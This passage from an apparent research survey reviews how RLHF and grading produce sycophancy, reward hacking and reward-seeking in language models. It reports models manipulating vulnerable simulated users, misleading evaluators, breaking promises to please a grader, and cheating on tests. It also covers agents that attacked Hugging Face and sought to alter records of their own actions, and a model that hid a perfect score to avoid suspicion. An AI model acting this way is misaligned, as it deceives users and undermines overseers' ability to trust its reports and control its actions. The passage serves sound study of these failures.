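Some labels in Anthropic's data contain little information about any goal. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) had new annotators re-examine a sample of the data. In one conversation, a user liked the idea of a board game for a date and asked what else the assistant would recommend. The original rater had chosen an answer that was only about board games over one that suggested dancing, a hike and cooking together.

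Such plain mistakes accounted for only 2% of the items on which the new annotators disagreed. In 37%, the annotators had different thresholds for what counted as good enough. In another 29%, they used different criteria, such as whether answering quickly is better than asking what the user needs, and in 28% the question was a matter of taste.

The new annotators also identified items in which both answers were bad. Both answers contained harmful suggestions in 39% of these items and were false or irrelevant in 36%. The original raters had no way to mark both answers as bad, so they had to pick one. Yeh and colleagues note that they may have relied on unimportant details. Random choices would largely cancel out in training, but if many raters relied on the same detail, such as which answer read more smoothly, a reward model could learn to reward it.

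These percentages cover only disputed and bad items, so they are not an error rate for the whole collection. They suggest that correcting obvious mistakes would resolve little of the disagreement. For many of these questions, people want different things, so there is no single intended goal for a model to learn.

### What reward models added

For the 266 misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored the sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction, such as "That seems wrong to me," 95% of the time. This comparison was uneven because the sycophantic answer was a persuasive paragraph. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

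Raters may not be responsible for all of that 45%. The researchers defined the hardest misconceptions as those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, so the reward model may also have lacked the knowledge to identify the right answer. It was also trained partly on an AI's judgements of harmlessness, though its data on helpfulness came from people.

The same reward model selected less sycophantic answers when the researchers added a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for a factual assessment that ignored the user's beliefs and the assistant agreed. The model must therefore have had some ability to recognise less sycophantic answers that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect. This resembles Harris and colleagues' results with labels describing the evaluator, except that nobody had trained this reward model to respond to the added text.

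A stronger test revealed sycophancy that the ordinary scores didn't show. The researchers told a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 answers about each misconception, and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, that answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always picked a truthful answer if there was one would have reduced this to about 25%. So for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, the reward model preferred a sycophantic answer to an available truthful one.

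Selecting answers with the reward model didn't always increase sycophancy, however. When the researchers instead used it to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an ordinary helpful model, that model repeated users' mistakes less often and adjusted its answers less to fit their beliefs. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 did give more biased feedback and repeat users' mistakes more often. But it was already sycophantic when this training began, so pretraining and the earlier fine-tuning probably contributed.

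Separating a reward model's bias from that of its raters requires having people and reward models judge the same answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs of answers, with three people per pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four open reward models.

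The exaggerated features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model, so people slightly disliked these features while the reward model clearly favored them. Across all the features, reward models' choices differed from the majority human choice on 39.4% of pairs.

The researchers describe this as models amplifying small imbalances in their training data, and the training labels partly support that. When only one of two answers used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time; when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. For jargon, this slight imbalance became a strong preference, and the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. But some of the difference may arise because the people who judged the rewritten answers were not those who had labelled the training data. Exaggerated jargon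 may also put people off more than the ordinary amount does.

Pretraining may also contribute. Clymer and colleagues found that reward models tended to favour the answer that was more probable under the original language model. This tendency could add to a bias without any influence from raters, though nobody has shown that it explains the preference for jargon or vagueness.

Sycophancy was an exception to the average pattern. The reward models chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, so they had not amplified people's overall preference for them. But their choices differed from people's on about 40% of the pairs, which means they often chose different sycophantic answers.

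Length is a clearer example of a surface cue. The rewritten answers used more words to give roughly the same information, and the reward models scored them higher 60.1% of the time. Singhal and colleagues had earlier found that length correlates with people's choices in preference datasets. Raters may have good reasons to choose longer answers, which often cover more. A reward model that learns to favour length will be right about many ordinary answers, but a model trained against it can raise its score by padding its answers.

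### AI judges with instructions to be kind

Developers also use language models as judges, in place of human raters or a trained reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three such judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, preferred the sycophantic answers about 75–85% of the time, while people did so about half the time. Replacing people with these judges would probably make the bias worse.

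A judge's instructions can add another bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." This is a mistake in data collection, like OpenAI's instruction to reward humility, which may have taught InstructGPT to hedge.

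They used the rules to train Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, on 20 values chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. For each value, they trained one model with rules that promoted it and another with rules that promoted its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to promote the values wrongly agreed with users 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% for those trained to promote the opposites. The difference was small, but it appeared for all 20 values and had grown throughout training. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions, so asking for a good quality doesn't generally produce sycophancy, and whether it does depends on how the rules define that quality.

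### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

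OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, gives a simpler explanation, which is that the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may like an answer at first and later regret following it. Wentworth had warned of this problem with advice whose harms take years to appear.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The results of its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations that could affect a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, and their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the results from users were positive.

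The trial with users could hardly have revealed the problem, because it relied on much the same approval as the new reward signal. If users reward flattery in training, they are likely to reward it in a trial too. The testers who felt uneasy came closer to applying an independent standard, since they judged the model against how OpenAI wanted it to behave.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it edited the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials go well.

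Pretraining alone can't explain the episode, because the previous version of GPT-4o behaved better. The added feedback is a plausible cause, but OpenAI called its account an early assessment and didn't publish separate results for each change, so it is unknown how much the feedback contributed.

### Answers that are harder to judge

An assistant can also win approval by making its mistakes harder to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied this with reading questions and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. People with relevant expertise judged a language model's answers from before and after RLHF.

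The researchers measured how often the model's answers were correct, how often people approved of them, and how often people approved of a wrong answer. For the last measure, they used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so an easier set of questions couldn't explain a change. Evaluators made more mistakes when judging the trained model's answers, and the model had not become better at the tasks.

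Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly both before and after training. Before training, evaluators approve 40 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, an approval rate of 55%. Afterwards, they approve 45 right answers and 30 wrong ones, a rate of 75%. The main change is that evaluators now accept twice as many wrong answers, but a developer who tracked only approval would conclude that the model had improved a lot.

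The researchers compared the same model before and after the additional training, so the change came from that training and not from pretraining alone. The result supports Wentworth's prediction that models would learn to make errors that raters don't notice, though a habit of writing plausible-looking answers would be enough to produce the same result.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

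Average ratings would hardly reveal a model that manipulates only vulnerable users. Suppose ordinary users approve of honest answers 80% of the time and vulnerable users 50% of the time, but vulnerable users always approve when they are manipulated. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a model that is honest with everyone gets an average approval of 79.4%. Manipulating only the vulnerable users raises the average to 80.4%, which would look like a slight improvement. Manipulating everyone could lower it sharply, because other users would object.

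This goes further than a general habit of agreeing, because the models changed their behaviour according to who would give the feedback. They had learned something about the process that produced their rewards, though perhaps only which signs marked a user as easy to influence and which response worked on such users. The researchers had built the vulnerability into the simulated users, so the result shows that training can lead a model to a weakness of this kind, but not how often real feedback would do so.

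### Sycophancy in recent models

The assistants in Sharma and colleagues' tests are now several generations old. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages written to invite agreement with a doubtful claim. A grader counted an answer as a failure if it didn't challenge a claim that needed correcting. In one check, the grader's verdicts matched the majority verdict of three researchers on 92% of examples.

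Rates of wrongful agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across the models tested. This wide range suggests that training on human judgements need not lead to much sycophancy. The results don't show which methods prevented sycophancy, because companies reveal little about how they train these models. The models tested also include some older and smaller ones, such as GPT-4o Mini.

The models gave in most often to users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, wrongly agreeing with 34.2% of their messages on average, compared with 14.0% for users who seemed open to it. Raters in the three preference collections also favoured agreement more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement. The models may have learned this pattern from ratings or from ordinary text, in which people often avoid arguing with someone stubborn.

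When OpenAI explained the GPT-4o episode, it said it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested something similar to memory by placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message. Wrongful agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 6.97 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

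The profile changed the models' behaviour without further training, new ratings or a new reward model. How far they agreed depended on information about the particular person. Some of this may be reasonable, since a profile can make a personal claim more believable, and the researchers had written each message to suit the person in the matching profile. The researchers also invented the users, so the figures don't estimate how often the problem occurs in real conversations.

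Newer models need more careful tests than the question "Are you sure?", because a model may change its answer on a second attempt even if nobody challenges it. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which covers eleven models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, therefore pairs each conversation with a control that differs only in the user's line.

### What better data can fix

Despite these faults, assistants follow the intended goal most of the time. Crowd workers usually preferred an explained correction to a persuasive falsehood, and Claude 2's reward model usually scored the correction higher. Even on messages designed to invite sycophancy, the 14 recent models usually avoided it, and they did so more often when users were open to disagreement. A model that had learned only to please would be sycophantic much more often.

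But a model that had learned what raters reward would also behave well on most inputs, so it is more useful to test whether better data improves behaviour where raters tend to be wrong.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that adding training pairs can bring reward models closer to people's judgements. In each added pair, a good answer beat a worse one with exaggerated jargon, vagueness or another unwanted feature. Disagreement between reward models and people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% overall. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. The reward models did about as well as before on a general test of quality.

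For sycophancy, disagreement between the reward models and people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The original reward models already chose sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, and the extra training widened that gap. It is unclear whether people's choices are the right standard here, since some of their preference for agreement may be a mistake. Better data can teach a reward model to avoid a feature, but that alone doesn't teach it when agreement is warranted.

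Developers can also clean the labels. Yeh and colleagues report that when several reward models together disagreed with an original label, the label was often a human mistake. Models trained on the cleaned data did much better than models trained on the original data. But reward models that learned from similar raters may share those raters' weaknesses, and the check would then miss shared mistakes, as Dawid and Skene's method does.

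Discarding user feedback would be a poor solution, because it contains corrections as well as flattery. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected users' complaints from real conversations and asked two models to improve the answers with or without seeing the complaints. Seeing them raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the stronger model and from 26% to 53% for the weaker one.

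An AI judge often failed to favour responses that had fixed a problem. When only the version written with feedback had fixed it, the judge preferred that version 34% of the time for the stronger model and 54% for the weaker one. These figures are uncertain because the automated check of whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with a human annotator on real conversations. In a cleaner test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted the errors themselves, and the check agreed well with human judgement. The judge still picked the stronger model's corrected answer only 54.6% of the time, so a developer who relied on the judge instead of users would lose many genuine corrections.

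## Models that work out how they are scored

A chat assistant can become sycophantic by picking up a few habits that raters like, without representing the raters. Some recent models seem to go further. Their written reasoning mentions hidden tests and what the *grader* (whatever assigns the score) will accept, and their behaviour can depend on how they represent the grader. In most of these cases, the grader is a program rather than a person.

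A model may work out how it is scored even if its labels are too noisy to reveal how people produce them, as Wentworth hoped they could be. It can also learn about graders by reading about them.

### What counts as evidence

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that scores well only through good habits is not reward-seeking, but it behaves like a reward-seeking model whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

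The easiest evidence to collect is what a model writes while it reasons. If it writes that a hidden test probably checks for a certain function, and then adds the function, it has some representation of the test. But written reasoning doesn't always match what a model does, and a model can represent its grader without writing about it.

A more informative test is to change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes. The strongest evidence would be a model exploiting a flaw in its grader that it was never rewarded for exploiting during training.

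### Beliefs that come from documents

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used invented documents to give models beliefs about what reward models prefer. According to Højmark and colleagues, the models then generalised to act on those beliefs. Because the researchers induced this behaviour deliberately, the study shows that models can act on what they have read about a grader, but not that ordinary training leads them to do so.

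Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, used a similar technique to test models that nobody had trained to please a grader. They fine-tuned each model on about 9,000 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe what the grader and others prefer. The documents never show an AI model acting on these preferences, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. The researchers didn't state the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may treat such a statement as a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one example and chose the users' preferred coding style.

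A model that learns that graders like double quotation marks in code may conclude that users like them too. The documents therefore always set the grader against someone else, such as OpenAI's leadership. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers double quotes and the leadership single ones, and another copy learns the reverse. The researchers then compare how often the copies use double quotes:

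gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when the leadership prefers them

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please graders, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. The gaps usually matched the party each version was trained to please, except that the one trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests.

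They then tested four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often. Their choices between users, the leadership and EU law changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described.

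Quotation marks are harmless, but another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
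| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint broke promises about as often before it was given any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to do so. It mostly stopped when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, even though they also said that the leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify records, showed a similar pattern.

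The late checkpoint therefore meets the second standard of evidence, and the coding-style results come close to the third. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that cheated on coding tests. On one style choice, its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The invented documents never mentioned the kind of cheating it had learned, so it had learned something broader than that. For a version of Kimi K2.5 that Redwood also trained to cheat, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

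These results hold only if the documents changed the beliefs they were meant to change and little else. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a model that shows no gap may still be reward-seeking. The trend comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks.

### Reasoning about grading in ordinary training

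Models also reason about grading when nobody has planted any beliefs. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined the same stage of o3's training. Metagaming is its term for reasoning about scoring or oversight outside the scenario a model has been given. This reasoning became more common during training, in tests of both capability and alignment. The increase also occurred where the length of reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it.

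Much of this reasoning had no clear effect. In one scenario, a model had to give a safety board a copy of answers it had submitted privately. During training it reasoned about more and more possible forms of oversight and reward, but by the end it misbehaved about as often as it had at the start.

Højmark and colleagues ran two o3 checkpoints on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. The models reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so counting only the written reasoning would miss some cases. In one example the researchers selected, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model did not follow the user's request.

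Anthropic has also looked for signs of this inside its models. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports internal signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. For Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward during training. This is direct evidence that the model was using the representation. Observing its behaviour or reading its written reasoning can't provide such evidence.

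Safety training doesn't reliably remove metagaming. In an impossible coding task, it appeared in 62.1% of samples from the late o3 checkpoint and 58.3% from the released model. In the test with falsified records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about graders.

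Adding new labelled examples can weaken a model's reliance on a surface cue, but it may not correct a model that seeks reward. If such a model correctly predicts the new labels, it will score well on them, and training will have nothing to correct. Inoculation prompting can help by narrowing the difference between what developers reward and what they intend, but Højmark and colleagues regard it as only a partial remedy.

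### Effort spent on the scorer

Cheating on tests is easier to observe than a model's beliefs about its graders. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbade. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

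| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these numbers robust. They show how much the model's apparent ability depended on exploiting the tests, but cheating alone is weak evidence that the model internally represented a grader. It could have learned to look for answers wherever they might be because doing so had earned reward. METR also observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment, which makes such a habit a less complete explanation. It noted that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat.

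An incident the following month provides better evidence. OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reviewed about 1,300 transcripts for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked rather than stealing the answers.

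An error in the test had made many of these agents' tasks impossible to complete as intended. These agents had found another way to produce answers, but they expected a language model to read the record of their actions and reject any answer they had not reached in the intended way. They got this idea from a paper describing the test. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not included such a check, and the answers would have passed.

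The agents worried about a check that didn't exist, which a habit of doing whatever earns points in this test would not have led them to do. They were acting on a false belief about the scorer. This unplanned incident resembles the experiments with invented documents in that way.

At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts were clearly interested in altering the record of their own actions. Whenever they explained why, they mentioned the automated scorer rather than human readers. They seemed unconcerned that a scorer could also read their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on written reasoning, though they also consider that the agents may have learned it from the paper or other background knowledge.

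The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and those agents were often unreliable. The sample also included only agents that had used the shared message board, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, so it doesn't show how common this interest in the scorer was.

### Habits or aims

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce models that pursue reward. He said that reward strengthens whatever led to it. Suppose someone presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the robot's tendencies to recognise rubbish and pick it up, but not plans to press the button, unless the robot was already acting on such plans. A robot that had come to value tidying might avoid the button, because pressing it could change the robot's goals and leave the rubbish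 on the floor.

He also did not accept the argument that, because training selects for high reward, it must produce models that pursue reward. Training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot's target is the only red object in the room, training can equally well produce a robot that goes to red objects. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their goal.

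Habit can explain much of the cheating. A model that has often earned reward by getting failing tests to pass may do whatever makes them pass, without considering who is checking. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026) includes a dispute about this explanation. One participant argued that Claude Opus seems to obey "an overpowering urge", because it hardly adjusts to observations that should matter to a model trying to satisfy a user or fool a careless judge. A reply cited experiments by Højmark and colleagues as evidence that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants.

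The reply is better supported for the late o3 checkpoint, because fixed habits don't explain why new information about the grader would change how often a model keeps its promises. Turner had noted two conditions that might alter his conclusion, and both apply to today's language models. He had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model, which already knows what graders and rewards are. He also thought that training on many kinds of task might strengthen thinking about reward, because such thinking helps with all of them, unlike a habit specific to one task. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern objected more generally that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target.

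However, Turner's main claim was about what he called a reward optimizer, an agent that reliably chooses reward when it can either get reward or complete the task, but not both. The tests described here don't offer that choice. The o3 checkpoint broke its promise in order to finish the task, and code works with either kind of quotation mark. Training may have strengthened a general routine of working out what a grader checks and then doing it. That routine would require a representation of the grader, but it would have developed in the way Turner describes.

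A model might also seek high scores as a means to something else, such as preventing developers from changing it. Asking the model why it seeks them is unlikely to settle this. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that nearly any question that touched on reward led one model to reason in layers about what the testers wanted it to think they wanted, and that this reasoning could support almost any interpretation.

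### From programs to people

Most of these models were responding to scoring programs, which are easier to work out than human raters because they apply the same rules every time and a model in training can try many solutions against them. Human raters differ from one another, and the model usually doesn't know who will judge its answer. Explicit reasoning about graders seems rare in ordinary chat. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03% of the assistant turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model may rely on habits of pleasing users in conversation, but reason about graders in tasks that resemble those in its reinforcement learning.

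The rates from coding tests are therefore weak evidence of how often models represent human raters, though they are more relevant to whether models could do so. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were preparing for a judge that would read an account of their work and decide whether it looked legitimate, which is much closer to a rater's job than running a test is. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was predicting what would make an observer suspicious, and pretraining text contains plenty of information about that.

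If people are the graders, a reward-seeking model would behave like the human simulator in the vault example and give the answer that a person would accept. The models that learned to manipulate vulnerable simulated users had adapted to who was giving the feedback, but training had rewarded that manipulation directly. Researchers could use invented documents about human raters to test whether a model also adapts to preferences it has only read about. One copy of a chat model could learn from the documents that raters favour a harmless style of answer that users dislike, and another could learn the reverse. If both copies follow the raters' preference, they are using what they know about raters, because no rating taught them that preference.

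## How the outcome changes with more data, more training and larger models

If Wentworth is right about the window, performance on the goal should rise and then fall as an experiment makes human judgements more informative step by step.

Several experiments have produced a curve of that shape, but they didn't all increase the same thing. Developers can collect more labels, collect more accurate ones, train harder against a fixed reward model, or start from a more capable model. Training harder adds no information about the raters, so a fall in that case needs a different explanation.

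### Training harder against the same reward model

The best-known curve comes from the summarising experiment that Simplicia cited. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people compare summaries of Reddit posts and trained a reward model on their choices. They then trained several language models to score well on an early version of that reward model, each with a different penalty for moving away from its starting point, so some moved much further than others. Labellers compared the resulting summaries with those the posters had written.

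Labellers liked the summaries more after light optimisation. As optimisation increased, their approval fell behind what the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries the model scored highest tended to be the ones labellers liked least.

This fall differs from the one Wentworth predicted. A model beyond the upper edge of his window gives raters what they choose, even when they choose wrongly, so they should be pleased with it. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers were not pleased, because the reward model no longer predicted their preferences. The researchers attributed this to the model's limited capacity and the narrow range of summaries it was trained on.

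Length, a surface cue, may have contributed, because the largest reward model used in the main experiments relied on it more than people did. In a separate test, people made small edits that improved a summary. When an edit also shortened the summary, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the curve more exactly by replacing the human judges with a model. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, compared pairs of answers and always chose the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those choices. They then optimised answers against the small models and checked the results with the large model's score, which they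 call the gold score. *Overoptimization* is training against a proxy past the point where the intended goal, here the gold score, stops improving.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. The other method was reinforcement learning. The gold score followed a slightly different formula for each:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

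reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold score, scaled so that the starting model scores 0 and one unit is one standard deviation. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the starting one, using natural logarithms. α sets how fast the score rises, and β sets how strongly the small reward model's faults lower it. Gao and colleagues fitted α and β to their results separately for each method.

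For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of answers. The table shows an example with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (approximate) | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Choosing the best of 22,000 answers is no better here than choosing the best of six. With best-of-n selection, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the scores for up to 60,000.

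The large reward model supplied the labels and also defined what counted as good, so none of the labels was wrong. The gold score rose and then fell with no human error to exploit. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike those the small reward models had learned from. They call the absence of human error the main limitation of their work, and mention the robot hand as an example of what their setup leaves out.

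The researchers also tested the penalty that Simplicia trusted to keep a model close to its starting point. A stronger penalty stopped training sooner, but at any given distance from the starting point, the gold score was no better than without a penalty. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

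The same curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge, and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted those results too.

Extreme optimisation can produce text that neither the goal nor the raters' habits would favour. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found meaningless text that a top-ranked reward model scored well above GPT-5's answers, although the model gave random gibberish low scores.

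There is strong evidence that optimisation first raises the gold score and then lowers it, but the fall comes from reward models that predict the judge badly on outputs unlike their training data. Developers can optimise further before the score peaks if they keep retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons. Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds of retraining would add βd log k to the final gold score, assuming that α and β stay the same. As with the robot hand, retraining would not correct mistakes that raters keep making, so more of the remaining risk comes from the raters as the reward model gets better at predicting them.

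### More labels from the same judge

Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that rough threshold, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. Repeating the same comparisons made little difference, while adding new ones helped. Guessing gives a prediction error of 0.693 on their scale. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons to 0.655.

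The result was similar with human labels, at least for predicting the labellers' choices. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, and each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the number of labels and the strength of optimisation combine. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence allowed from the starting model, the gain in true score grows roughly in proportion to

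√min(log M, K)

Whichever is scarcer, comparisons or optimisation, limits the outcome. Extra optimisation needs enough comparisons to provide a reliable signal, and extra comparisons go unused if there is too little optimisation.

The researchers tested the part about M, the number of comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons and recorded the best true score each could reach. That score rose steadily but ever more slowly as the number of comparisons grew. √log M also grows slowly, rising by only about 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the √log M formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the best score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain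 than its upward direction.

The formula also suggests that the sensible limit on K grows with log M, so going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 allows about 6.2 more units of divergence before overoptimisation becomes a risk. A developer who collects more labels but keeps the old limit doesn't get the full benefit of the extra labels.

In another version, Aouad and colleagues made the judge unreliable, so that 33.6% of the labels differed from its true preference. The same trend appeared, with a slightly looser fit. But this version tested only random errors, because the judge was most likely to err when it scored two answers almost equally, and no feature of the answers biased its errors in a consistent direction.

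More labels therefore bring steady improvement with diminishing returns, at least where the judge defines the goal. These experiments could not have shown a point beyond which more labels make results worse, because they counted predicting the judge perfectly as complete success. Their results are thus compatible with the fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw when they checked student models against the right answers.

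### A few good labels or many poor ones

Wentworth requires that data be too poor to reveal the judging process. Accurate labels in effect meet this requirement, because a model can't improve its predictions by learning mistakes that raters don't make. The requirement is therefore no reason to prefer inaccurate labels. In practice, though, accurate labels are expensive.

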